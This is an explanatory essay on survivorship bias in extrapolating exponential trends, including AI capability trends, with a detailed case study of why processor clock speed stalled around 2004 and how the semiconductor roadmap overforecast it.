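# Survivorship bias in trend extrapolation and the lessons of stalled exponentials

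## Exponential trends and survivorship bias

Survivorship bias in trend extrapolation is the error of judging how long a trend will last by comparing it only with trends that did last. Trend extrapolation is an ordinary forecasting method in which the forecaster fits a line or curve to past data and extends it into the future, as Tsai, Berleant and colleagues explain in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023). The best-known example is from 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on leading chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. From those six years of data, he estimated that similar progress would last another decade or longer.

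People who extrapolate an exponential trend often argue that the measure has doubled steadily for years, and that similar measures with steady doubling kept doubling, so this one will too. Anyone can check the first premise against the data. The strength of the second depends on how the forecaster chose the similar measures. If the forecaster chose them because they kept doubling, the group would contain no stalls however common stalls are, so it provides no evidence about whether the new measure will keep doubling.

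Versions of the second premise appear in the research literature. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, a 2020 paper, cites a "consistent body of empirical evidence" that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, make the broader claim that this holds for "all technological domains that have been measured". The qualifier "that have been measured" matters because a technology is included only if someone thought its progress worth recording or could find existing records. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), state that they chose their cost data mainly by availability.

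AI forecasters rely on extrapolation because no accepted theory predicts what a future model will be able to do, while some records of past progress, such as the length of the tasks that models complete, fit an exponential closely, as David Rein of the evaluation group METR said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that over a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws linking computing power to capability, and that another year or two of the same trend would probably bring AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

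### Exponential trends, slowdowns and stalls

An exponential trend is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. Suppose a device scores 100 on some measure in 2010 and the score doubles every two years. It reaches 200 in 2012, 400 in 2014 and 3,200 in 2020. This two-year doubling time means growth of about 41% a year. On an ordinary graph the early years look flat, and more than half of the rise falls in the last two years. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal height, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,600 to 3,200, and the trend becomes a straight line. Part of the trend's appeal is that this line can be extended with a ruler.

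Woo and Magee write the same thing as

$$P(t) = P(t_0)\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

where $P$ is performance, $t_0$ is a starting date and $k$ is the yearly rate of improvement. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / k$, or roughly 0.69 divided by $k$. An exponential trend need not be fast. In their data the work that a tractor engine gets from a gallon of fuel improved at 2.8% a year, a doubling every 25 years, while a measure of magnetic resonance imaging that combines resolution, scan time and cost improved at 47.5%, a doubling every year and a half.

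An exponential trend can slow, meaning that growth continues at a lower rate, or stall, meaning that it flattens or reverses and stays that way. The device that scored 3,200 in 2020 would reach 51,200 by 2028 on its original trend. If its doubling time lengthened to four years in 2020, it would reach 12,800, and its line on a logarithmic scale would bend but keep climbing. If the trend flattened in 2020, the score would still be 3,200 in 2028, and a forecast that extended the original trend would be sixteen times too high.

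It can be hard to tell from a single fitted growth rate which of these happened. Woo and Magee's figures for computed tomography (CT) scanners show improvement of 181% a year from 1971 to 1976, 85% from 1971 to 1985 and 37% from 1971 to 2006. The later figures include the fast early years, so growth near the end was presumably well below 37%. Growth may have slowed or come close to stalling, and we can't tell which from the average. A stall is also hard to identify as it happens, because it is defined as "lasting" and nobody can know yet whether a flat stretch will last. The 2020 paper on improvement rates mentions that the performance of optical photolithography, the use of light to print circuits on chips, flattened for a while but did not stay flat, so this was a pause.

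A trend with a ceiling is usually modelled with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest halfway up and levels off towards a limit. Its formula has one more parameter than the exponential's, which sets the height of the limit. The early part of the curve is nearly exponential, so it is very hard to tell from a true exponential. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on AI forecasting, illustrates the curve with the total number of cases in an epidemic. Cases multiply as patients infect others, until most people have had the disease and few are left to catch it. A trend can also stop abruptly, without levelling off first, such as when a programme loses its funding.

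### Performance, cost and adoption

Comparisons between trends often mix quantities that flatten for different reasons. Performance is what a device does, such as the speed of an aircraft or the number of transistors on a chip. Cost per unit is what a buyer pays for a given amount of that performance. Adoption is the share of possible buyers who own the device.

Adoption has a ceiling because no more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator, but that ceiling doesn't imply that refrigerators will stop improving. Tsai and colleagues left studies of adoption out of their review because they wanted forecasts of technical performance. Woo and Magee tested whether the underlying technology improved more slowly once a product had spread, using 18 products from the automobile to the DVD player. They found no consistent difference, as the rate of improvement was lower in the later period for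 ten products and higher for eight. They conclude that adoption slows because the market fills up, while performance keeps improving.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it sounds. The "later" period for each product starts in the same year as the early one and therefore includes it, which blurs any change. It also ends when half of the possible buyers own the product, which is about where an S-shaped adoption curve is steepest, before the market begins to saturate. All 18 products passed that halfway mark, so the sample leaves out products that buyers abandoned early, for which progress may well have stopped along with sales.

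Cost per unit often follows production more closely than time, a pattern known as Wright's law or the experience curve. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* gives the standard example. Ten doublings of capacity at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. But the price falls exponentially over time only while capacity grows exponentially. If capacity doubles every three years, the price drops about 7% a year. If doubling slows to every six years, the annual drop shrinks to under 4%, even though each doubling still cuts the price by around 20%.

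Many published series combine two of these quantities. Woo and Magee note that researchers usually measure performance as output divided by price or by some other constraint, such as volume. Performance per dollar can keep rising for years after a device stops improving, because the device gets cheaper. Whether such a trend "kept going" depends on whether the forecaster cares about the device's performance or its performance per dollar.

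### How survivors mislead

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members that succeeded. The usual illustration is a story about bombers. In the popular version, the US military in 1943 finds that returning planes have most of their damage on the fuselage and little around the engines, so it plans to armour the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald objects that the engines need the armour, because planes hit there did not come back.

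Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* compares the story with the surviving documents and finds little support for its dramatic details. Wald's eight memoranda are technical, only one deals with the different parts of a plane, and none advises the military what to do. The reasoning attributed to Wald is real, however. W. Allen Wallis, his colleague in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over a plane, which implied that hits were more dangerous on the parts where returning planes had few.

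Most of Wald's work concerned a simpler question, the chance that a plane survives a hit. In Casselman's example, 400 planes set out and 380 return, of which 320 are undamaged and 60 have between one and five hits. Somebody who inspected only the 60 damaged planes would conclude that hits never bring a plane down, because all of them had survived. Wald's method also counts the 20 missing planes. If enemy fire downed all 20 and every hit carries the same risk, the chance of surviving each hit must be about 85%. On that estimate, about 12 of the lost planes went down at the first hit and 5 at the second. The correction requires knowing how many planes set out, which nobody could learn by inspecting the ones that returned.

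Investment funds are a better-documented case, and the size of the error has been measured. Funds tend to disappear because they performed badly, as Elton, Gruber and Blake note in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996). Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), assembled records of 2,071 US share funds that operated between 1962 and 1995. By the end of that period 725 of them had disappeared, and these had underperformed the survivors by about 4% a year. Some commercial databases listed only the funds still in business, so averaging the returns in them would have overstated the typical fund's performance.

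Survivorship bias in fund returns grows with the length of the record. Carhart and colleagues put it at 0.07% a year in one-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. They show that if one bad year were enough to close a fund, the yearly bias would be the same for any length of sample. In practice, managers seem to close funds after several poor years, so the survivors in a long sample have passed many overlapping tests. Nobody has shown that the same calculation applies to technology trends, but the result is a reason for care with collections of very long, very smooth curves, which can look like the most solid evidence available.

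Survivorship bias can distort an average even when only some of the failures drop out of the record. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of US share funds merged or closed within the following five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. Because the worst funds dropped out more often, the average of the remaining funds overstates the performance of the whole group.

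Suppose a forecaster presents ten past trends, all of which continued. If the forecaster drew them at random from the trends running at some earlier date, this is strong evidence that trends usually continue. Ten out of ten would happen about 35% of the time if nine in ten such trends continue, but only about 0.1% of the time if half do, so the result favours the higher rate by roughly 350 to 1. If the forecaster picked the ten because they continued, ten out of ten was certain at either rate. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and the list should not change anyone's estimate of how often trends continue, in either direction.

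The Astral Codex Ten essay has a "hall of fame" of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten: falling birth rates, the spread of solar power, and METR's graph of AI capabilities. These three examples are enough to show, as the essay intends, that a trend need not bend when a sceptic expects it to. The essay also acknowledges that every exponential ends, and gives the airspeed record, which has stood unbroken at about 3,500 km/h, as an example. The hall of fame cannot show how often trends outlast forecasts that they will flatten, because it includes only trends that did. It also mixes a demographic rate, an adoption curve and a measure of performance.

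Fund analysts use Wald's remedy for survivorship bias. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Measuring the Managers* (2026) uses every fund that existed at the start of the period as its denominator, and counts those that merged or closed as underperformers. The equivalent for technology would be a list of the trends under way at some past date, chosen without regard to what happened to them later.

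## How stalled trends go missing from the evidence

Forecasters rarely have a list of every trend that was under way at some past date. They work from the records, graphs and famous examples they can find, and these are more likely to omit stalled trends than surviving ones. A stalled trend can drop out when researchers collect data, stop updating it or join one measure to another, when writers choose examples, and when forecasters decide which trends to forecast.

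### The theory of undersampled failure

Organisational researchers worked out the general theory for companies. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) starts from the fact that the companies we can observe are the ones that survived when many others failed. Books and the business press concentrate on the most successful survivors. Denrell shows that under these conditions a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance among all companies, including those that failed.

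Suppose that 100 cautious companies each earn 5% a year, while of 100 risky companies, 50 earn 20% and 50 lose 10%. Both groups average 5%. If the companies that lose money close, an observer sees cautious companies earning 5% and risky ones earning 20%, and concludes that risky companies earn more on average.

The idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004), who profiled him for Stanford's business school. The speaker described these founders as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought anyone would need the same traits "to fail spectacularly", because a persuasive founder with a bad idea can lose a lot of other people's money. Similarly, a forecaster may notice that long-lasting technology trends had heavy investment and committed engineers, but this explains little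 until somebody checks whether the stalled trends had them too.

### A hundred trends

Suppose a hundred exponential trends start in the same year, and each has a 5% chance of stalling, called the hazard rate, in every year it is still running. After 20 years, $100 \times 0.95^{20}$, or about 36, are still running and the other 64 have stalled. A researcher who then collects only the running trends finds 36 unbroken records and no stalls.

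Those 36 records can be badly misleading, because together they contain about 720 years of growth without a stall. If a random sample had produced that result, a standard calculation would put the hazard rate below about 0.4% a year with 95% confidence. The true rate is 12 times that limit. About 14 of the 36 trends will stall over the next decade, compared with the one or two expected even at the upper limit.

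The size of the error depends on how many stalls are missing, and that number grows with time:

| Hazard rate | Stalled after 10 years | Stalled after 20 years | Stalled after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 18 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| 5% a year | 40 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| 10% a year | 65 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The example assumes that all trends have the same hazard rate. If some are less likely to stall than others, they make up a growing share of the survivors, so a long record is some evidence that a trend is one of them. But a sample of survivors can't show how much less likely they are to stall, because their records would look just as unbroken if they had only been lucky.

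### Gaps in the records

Measuring a long-term rate of improvement takes many years of records. By 2020 researchers had reliable measurements for a little over 30 technologies, which accounted for less than 15% of US patents, according to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. Some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, had rarely if ever been measured this way. The evidence therefore includes trends that lasted long enough for someone to build a record and omits those that stalled early. In the example, a researcher who requires ten years of growth excludes 40 of the 64 trends that stall. Of the 60 trends that qualify, 24 stall by year 20, so the researcher reports that 40% of trends stall within 20 years when the true figure is 64%.

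Later studies can inherit a choice about which technologies to include. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) took its data from a set that earlier researchers had narrowed to technologies with significant improvement.

The 2020 paper tried to fill the gap by estimating rates for 1,757 technologies from the pattern of citations between their patents. The average was 19% a year, and more than 60% of the technologies improved by less than 12.5%. Some of the unmeasured technologies improve quickly, since the fastest estimates were mostly for software. But these estimates can't reveal the missing stalls. The researchers fitted their formula to 30 technologies that already had long records, and it gives each technology one constant rate, even if the technology improved quickly and then stalled.

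Stalls can also go missing from a series that someone did start. A flat line gives the compiler little to report, so the compiler may stop updating the series, which then ends while the trend still seems to be rising. In the hundred-trends example, the trends spend about 1,280 years in total at risk of stalling during the first 20 years. Dividing the 64 stalls by that total gives the correct hazard rate of 5% a year. If compilers abandon half of the stalling series just before the stall shows, the estimate falls to 2.5%, and if they abandon all of them, it falls to zero. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how often compilers drop a series for this reason.

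A series that ends for a reason unrelated to its trend does less harm than one dropped because it turned dull, provided that the forecaster counts only the years it covers. *How predictable is technological progress?* takes many of its chemical prices from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop around then. Chemical prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1974, as Christopherson describes in *Product Pricing in the Chemical Industry*. The series cover the years of falling prices and none of the rise, but the rise came too late to be the reason they ended. A few more years of data would not necessarily have shown a stall, since general inflation was high at the time and the increase may not have lasted.

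### Splicing

Splicing is joining different measures or technologies into one series so that they look like a single continuous trend. This is easy to do with Moore's law. Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Communications of the ACM*, point out that people have used the name for the doubling of components on a chip, of computing speed and of technology adoption, although Moore's original observation covered only components. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, describes how people stretched a claim about the cost of making chips to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. A writer can therefore usually find a version that still holds. For example, when processor clock speed levelled off in the early 2000s, chipmakers added more cores and computing power kept rising.

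Switching measures makes it much easier to show unbroken progress. Suppose a field has five independent measures of progress, each with a 5% chance of stalling in any given year. Any one measure has a 36% chance of still rising after 20 years, but the chance that at least one is still rising is 89%. A writer who chooses the measure after seeing the data can therefore show 20 years of "continuous" progress in nearly nine out of ten such fields, even though almost two thirds of the individual measures have stalled.

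Writers also splice several technologies into a single trend. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's well-known graph of computing speed rises by a factor of about 100 trillion between 1900 and 2000 and spans five families of technology. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* analyses six series for storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. It concludes that growth was faster than exponential, with doubling times getting shorter. Series that long have to join several technologies, and where an old technology reached its limit, the line continues with the next one.

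Some researchers leave out stalled trends by definition. The 2020 paper on improvement rates defines a technology's long-term trend by its record-breaking results alone and excludes the curves of individual components and product generations. If one design levels off and another overtakes it, the series doesn't show the levelling off.

Splicing different devices into one series can be the right choice, because somebody who needs computing power has no reason to care which device supplies it. Kressel argues in an essay for the OECD that a single metric can mislead because unexpected innovations restart progress after an established approach reaches diminishing returns. A spliced series is fair evidence about computing power if the forecaster chose the quantity and its unit before seeing which measures kept rising, but it is poor evidence about how long any one device will keep improving.

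A spliced series also doesn't show how often a technology reaches its limit and no new design arrives to resume progress. Denning and Lewis argue that companies keep exponential growth going by jumping to a new technology when the current one nears its limit, and they expect this to continue for decades. Their examples are mostly jumps that worked. They mention cars as a field without a comparable path, since no known technology would let a car travel 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. To estimate the chance that the next jump succeeds, a forecaster would need many more cases like the car.

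### Famous trends and long-running trends

Even with complete records, people would cite some trends far more than others. Moore's 1965 paper based its forecast on a graph of five points, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* recounts. People know that graph because the forecast came true. Other engineers presumably drew similar graphs whose forecasts failed, and nobody has a reason to reprint them.

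Trends are more likely to become famous if they are fast, as well as if they last. Vaclav Smil writes in IEEE Spectrum that most gains in energy, materials and transport are 1.5% to 3% a year, which means a doubling every 23 to 46 years. For example, the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell from about 50 gigajoules in 1950 to less than 20 in 2010. Moore's law is unusually fast by comparison, but this isn't evidence that other trends stall more often, since steelmaking kept improving for 60 years.

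MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey by a research institute concerned with AI risk, looked for both kinds of trend. It found that the amount of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, that a dollar buys had grown almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. Growth did not stall, but a forecaster who cited only the more famous trend in transistors per chip would miss the slowdown.

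A list of successes can also go out of date. Astral Codex Ten's hall of fame of trends that outlasted predictions of flattening includes falling birth rates, but the same essay mentions that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened in 2025.

Few people write forecasts about a trend that stalled after two years. A trend has often been running for a decade or more by the time it attracts attention, and people ask about its future partly because it has not stalled. Forecasters should therefore compare it with other trends that had lasted as long, including those that stalled soon afterwards.

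In the hundred-trends example, 36 trends are still running at year 20 and about 21 at year 30, so a 20-year-old trend has about a 60% chance of lasting another decade. A forecaster who looks only at trends that reached year 30 would put the chance at 100%. A sceptic could make the reverse mistake and put it at about 21%, because only about 21 of the original hundred lasted 30 years. That estimate is too low because it counts the 64 trends that stalled before year 20, and a 20-year-old trend has already lasted longer than those.

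### Lists of famous stalls

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects some of these missing stalls. Its eleven data series come from a 1981 book on innovation and the organisation's own earlier study of discontinuous progress. They contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The record altitude for a crewed flight has not risen since 1970. The height of the tallest structure stayed flat for 46 years from 1963 and then rose again. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten orders of magnitude brighter in 16 years, and the record then stood for 19 years.

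These cases show that long stalls happen in very different fields, sometimes straight after rapid growth. Several plateaus coincide with the Second World War and may have happened because governments moved research to other priorities. AI Impacts suggests that cheaper fuel could weaken the incentive to build more efficient tractors.

The list's 23 periods of progress add up to about 460 years, so its 18 plateaus imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year. But that rate is partly a result of how the series were selected, because AI Impacts presents them as examples of progress stopping. AI Impacts also identified the plateaus by eye and counted some that lasted only five years, which might be better described as pauses. The list therefore can't support the page's general statement that trends "frequently plateau after decades of progress".

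Selecting cases because they failed can distort more than estimates of how common failure is. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) objected that researchers study fads by picking things that became popular and then faded. To test the effect of this selection, they tracked all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive between 1990 and 2006, including misspellings and words that never caught on. They fitted the same statistical model to the whole set and to the 977 words that had exceeded 54 mentions in a year and later dropped below 7.

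Across all the words, a rise in one year predicted about 21% fewer mentions the next year than no change did, with the level of popularity and other factors held constant. Among the 977 rise-and-fall cases, a rise predicted about 12% more. A researcher who had seen only those cases would have concluded that popularity builds momentum, although the full set showed the opposite.

Selection may not explain the whole reversal. The estimate for the 977 words is uncertain, and in a simulation where Denrell and Kovács set the true effect at 0.10, picking rise-and-fall cases raised the estimate only to 0.12. They suggest that momentum might be real for words already popular enough for people to notice their rise. Even so, their result is a reason not to infer the typical course of a trend from a collection of booms and busts.

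A forecaster can learn more from a list that includes both stalled and surviving trends. If heavy investment was equally common in both groups, for example, it probably doesn't explain why the survivors lasted. The list still doesn't show how often trends stall, because the forecaster chose how many of each to include. The table shows which questions a forecaster can answer with each kind of list.

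| How the forecaster chose the trends | Questions the list can answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| They continued | Can a trend outlast predictions that it will flatten? | How often do trends stall? Did the stalled ones have the same advantages? |
| They stalled | Do stalls happen, and how? | How often do trends stall? Did the survivors face the same obstacles? |
| Some continued and some stalled | Which conditions were more common among the stalls? | How often do trends stall? |
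| They were all under way at a past date | How often did such trends stall in the years that followed? | Will the hazard rate be the same in future? |

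## Processor clock speed

Processor clock speed grew exponentially for more than thirty years, then stalled around 2004. The semiconductor industry published year-by-year projections of clock speed before and after the stall, and some of the industry's engineers had described the obstacle in advance. The case therefore shows what forecasters could have known before the stall and why many of them extended the trend anyway.

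A processor works in steps, each started by a pulse from a regular electrical signal called the clock. In each step, signals pass through a chain of gates, which are small circuits made of transistors, and settle before the next step begins. The time from one pulse to the next is a clock cycle, and clock speed is the number of cycles per second, so a 1 gigahertz (GHz) processor completes a billion cycles a second.

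Engineers can raise clock speed by making each gate switch faster, usually with smaller transistors. They can also put fewer gates in each step, which lets the next pulse come sooner. An instruction then takes more steps, but pipelining lets the processor work on several instructions at once, each at a different step.

### The record up to 2004

*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) describes a database of 790 processors going back to Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971, which ran at up to 0.00074 GHz. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) gives later milestones of 0.1 GHz in 1991, 0.4 GHz in 1997, 2 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2005. From the 4004 to the 3.8 GHz chip, clock speed rose about 5,000-fold, doubling every 2.7 years on average.

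Growth in clock speed accelerated shortly before it stopped. It averaged 26% a year from 1991 to 1997 and 50% a year from 1997 to 2001, by Young's figures. Intel then doubled the clock speed of its Pentium 4 within two years, reaching 3.06 GHz in November 2002, according to the hardware review site AnandTech. Clock speed rose only 25% over the next two and a half years. A forecaster who fitted a line to the latest data in late 2002 would have predicted unusually fast growth just as growth was ending.

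Pipelining accounts for much of the increase. Intel's 386, released in 1985, handled an instruction in two steps, while the "Prescott" version of the Pentium 4 used more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if clock speed had risen only as fast as gate speed, the processors of 2012 would have run at about 0.5 GHz. Burger attributes growth of about 38% a year between 1990 and 2004 to faster transistors (17% a year) and pipelining (about 18% a year), which compound. Designers could not keep adding steps, because each step needs at least a few gates and part of every cycle is spent passing data to the next step.

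### One shrink, with and without a voltage drop

Faster transistors could have kept clock speed rising without more pipelining, but they also had to stay cool. The power that a chip uses for switching, nearly all of which becomes heat, is roughly

$$P \approx C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is capacitance (how much charge the circuits must move for each volt), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. Because voltage enters as a square, a small reduction in voltage saves a lot of power.

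In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same proportion, it switches faster and the heat per unit of area stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) works through one generation, in which every dimension shrinks by 30%. The table applies his figures to a design moved unchanged to the smaller transistors.

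| | Before the shrink | After, with voltage 30% lower | After, with voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power | 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Area | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 2.04 |

Designers usually filled the freed area with more transistors. Suppose a chip uses 50 watts and its successor is the same size, with twice as many transistors. With the voltage drop, the successor also uses 50 watts and runs 43% faster. Without the drop, it uses about 100 watts, and two more shrinks at the same voltage would raise that to about 400 watts.

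Real processors never followed the rule exactly. They stayed at 5 volts through several early generations, and Borkar found that clock speed doubled with each generation instead of rising by 43%. As a result, power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between the 386 and 2005, according to Danowitz and colleagues. They calculate that it would have risen about 200-fold without improvements such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip.

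A 2013 report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes how cheap air cooling handled this extra heat as chips went from one watt to more than 100. Much beyond 100 watts, a chip needs something like liquid cooling, which makes the system much more expensive. By about 2004 chips were close to this limit, and manufacturers needed the voltage to keep falling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

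A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Lowering the supply voltage alone makes the transistor switch more slowly, so designers have to lower the threshold too. But some current leaks through even when the gate voltage is below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By Borkar's figures, leakage in a chip at 100°C increases tenfold for every 0.1-volt drop in the threshold. Horowitz's *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS* points out that the physical quantity behind this rate depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor.

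Borkar assumed that the threshold voltage would start at 0.45 volts and fall by 15% per generation, and that leakage for a given transistor width would rise fivefold each time. The total width of the transistors on a chip would also grow by half, while the supply voltage fell by 30%. Leakage power would therefore rise about fivefold per generation, while switching power stayed the same. A chip that used 100 watts for switching and lost 1 watt to leakage would lose 5 watts to leakage after one generation, 25 after two and 125 after three.

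ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) explains that lowering the supply voltage further no longer makes sense once leakage is about half of total power. Prescott was close to that point. At 3.8 GHz it gave off up to 115 watts, and AnandTech reports estimates that 35% to 50% of this was leakage. Because the voltage could barely be lowered further, another shrink at a higher clock speed would have meant more heat per unit of area, as in the last column of the table.

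Keast, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *New Process Technologies*, gave more weight to a different leak, through the insulating layer under the gate electrode. They blamed the stall on this layer, which had stopped getting thinner in 2003 at about 1.2 nanometres, or three to four layers of molecules. They thought a better insulator might let clock speeds rise again. Intel began using one in 2007, but clock speeds did not return to their old growth rate, so the insulator cannot have been the only obstacle.

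A faster clock was also becoming less useful. Fetching data from main memory could take about 200 clock cycles, compared with four for a multiplication, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, a history of the period. Raising the clock speed without speeding up the memory makes the processor spend more cycles waiting.

### The forecasts and the outcome

According to AnandTech, Intel announced in spring 2002 that it had "positive indications" that it could take the Pentium 4's design "to the 10 GHz space". The company expected the Prescott version to reach 5 GHz, but it reached only 3.8 GHz. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Prescott's successor, Tejas. KubeDojo cites reports that early Tejas samples had used about 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz. Intel did not publicly blame heat for the cancellation, and said that it was bringing forward dual-core chips.

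The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a regularly updated industry document that set out 15 years of targets for chipmakers and their suppliers. Sandia found that its clock-speed projections up to 2004 roughly matched the fastest processors in leading supercomputers. The next full edition, ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), projected that clock speed would rise by about 17% a year after 2007. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) cut the projected rate to about 8%.

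| Edition | Assumed growth | Figure for 2007 | Figure for 2012 | Figure for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 17% a year | 9.3 GHz | 20.1 GHz | 73.1 GHz |
| 2007 | about 8% a year | 4.7 GHz | 6.8 GHz | 12.4 GHz |

Sandia attributes the 20 GHz projection to 2006, but it was already in the 2005 edition. A later edition cut the projected growth rate again, to about 4% a year. Sandia dates this cut to 2012, although the lower rate may have appeared in the 2011 edition.

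Most of the change between the roadmap's 2005 and 2007 editions came from a lower starting point. The 2007 edition halved the figure for 2007, while its lower growth rate cut the projection for 2012 by only another third. The 2005 edition's figures were too high from the start, since it listed 5.2 GHz for 2005, when Intel's fastest chips ran at 3.8 GHz. Part of that gap may be a difference in definition, because the roadmap estimated the highest speed that the transistors allowed within a small area of the chip.

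Even so, the projection for 2012 was far too high. Sandia describes a ceiling of about 3 GHz from 2004 onwards, and IBM's POWER7, one of the faster server chips in its comparison, ran at 3.8 GHz. The record in 2012, counting chips that enthusiasts ran far beyond their rated speed, was 8.8 GHz, according to the encyclopedia article *Clock rate*.

The 17% forecast was already a slowdown from earlier growth of almost 40% a year. The 2005 edition correctly assumed that pipelining would contribute nothing after 2007, which left only the improvement in transistors. That improvement did continue for a while, and Sandia concludes that the projections were right about the transistors but wrong about the chips that designers could build from them. The roadmap did not anticipate that heat would prevent designers from using the better transistors to keep raising clock speed.

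The roadmap's projections were also used as evidence for long-run trends. A chart from a book by Ray Kurzweil, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, combines recorded speeds from 1976 to 1999 with the roadmap's 2002 projections for 2001 to 2016. Every point after 1999 was a forecast, so that part of the curve could not show a stall.

### Whether the stall was foreseeable

Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, warned in a 1999 paper that power would become the main limit on performance, about five years before clock speeds stalled. He calculated that if the trends in clock speed, chip size and other factors continued, a processor's power use would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or about 10,000 if the voltage stopped falling. Chips of the mid-1990s already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. As early as 1974, Dennard's paper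 had noted that a transistor's leakage behaviour does not scale.

Borkar did not predict that clock speed would stall. He recommended smaller chips and further voltage cuts, but leakage soon ruled out the cuts. Anyone who read his article as a sign of an immediate stall would also have been wrong, because clock speed almost quadrupled after the first 1 GHz processor came out in March 2000.

Forecasters also had a reason to expect a solution to the power problem. Chips had run into power limits before, and each time the industry had switched to a type of transistor circuit that used less power (Naffziger, 2006). The last of these switches, to CMOS, came in the 1980s. In 1999 the industry could reasonably hope for another such technology, although two or three earlier switches are weak evidence that a replacement will always arrive in time.

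Some pessimistic forecasts were wrong too. DeBenedictis (2010), in *Moore's Law*, describes a study from 2000 in which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin combined the roadmap with simulations of future processors. They expected performance to grow by about 12% a year, but it grew by about 30%. DeBenedictis explains that manufacturers let chips use more power than the study had assumed.

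By 2005 the evidence was much stronger, and a reader could have found the problem in the roadmap's own tables. The 2005 edition projects that between 2007 and 2012 clock speed will rise 2.2-fold, supply voltage will fall from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, and the chip's features will shrink by almost half. Combined with Borkar's rule that capacitance per unit of area rises as features shrink, the power formula implies that a chip of constant size would need more than two and a half times as much power. The same edition raises maximum power only from 189 to 198 watts, with no increase in maximum chip size. Designers could have closed some of the gap by keeping more of the chip idle, but the tables don't show how they would close the rest.

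DeBenedictis explains how such a projection could persist. The roadmap's transistor model was a spreadsheet with a column for each year and more than 100 rows of transistor properties. Its compilers began with an exponential target for speed. They then adjusted the inputs, including the dates at which new inventions would enter production, until the calculated speed matched the target, usually to one decimal place. These choices also determined how much power a whole chip would use, which the spreadsheet did not report.

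Assuming smooth exponential growth was a sensible way to plan, because it told suppliers what they would have to invent and when, but it made the forecast circular. The detailed engineering in the spreadsheet could easily be mistaken for independent support for the trend. The 2007 edition cut the growth rate, citing recent slowing and a limit of about 200 watts per chip, even though the 2005 edition had contained almost the same limit.

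Forecasters could therefore have foreseen the heat problem by 1999, but not when clock speed would stall or that there would be no way around the problem. By 2005 clock speed had been almost flat for more than two years and forecasters could calculate how much heat faster chips would produce, so anyone predicting 20 GHz by 2012 needed a specific reason to expect less heat.

### What continued

Transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous after 2004. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that the number of transistors per processor grew about 16,000-fold in the 25 years after the 386. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A Stanford group led by Kunle Olukotun had argued for this approach in 1996, IBM began selling a two-core server chip in 2001, and Intel and AMD released two-core desktop chips in 2005.

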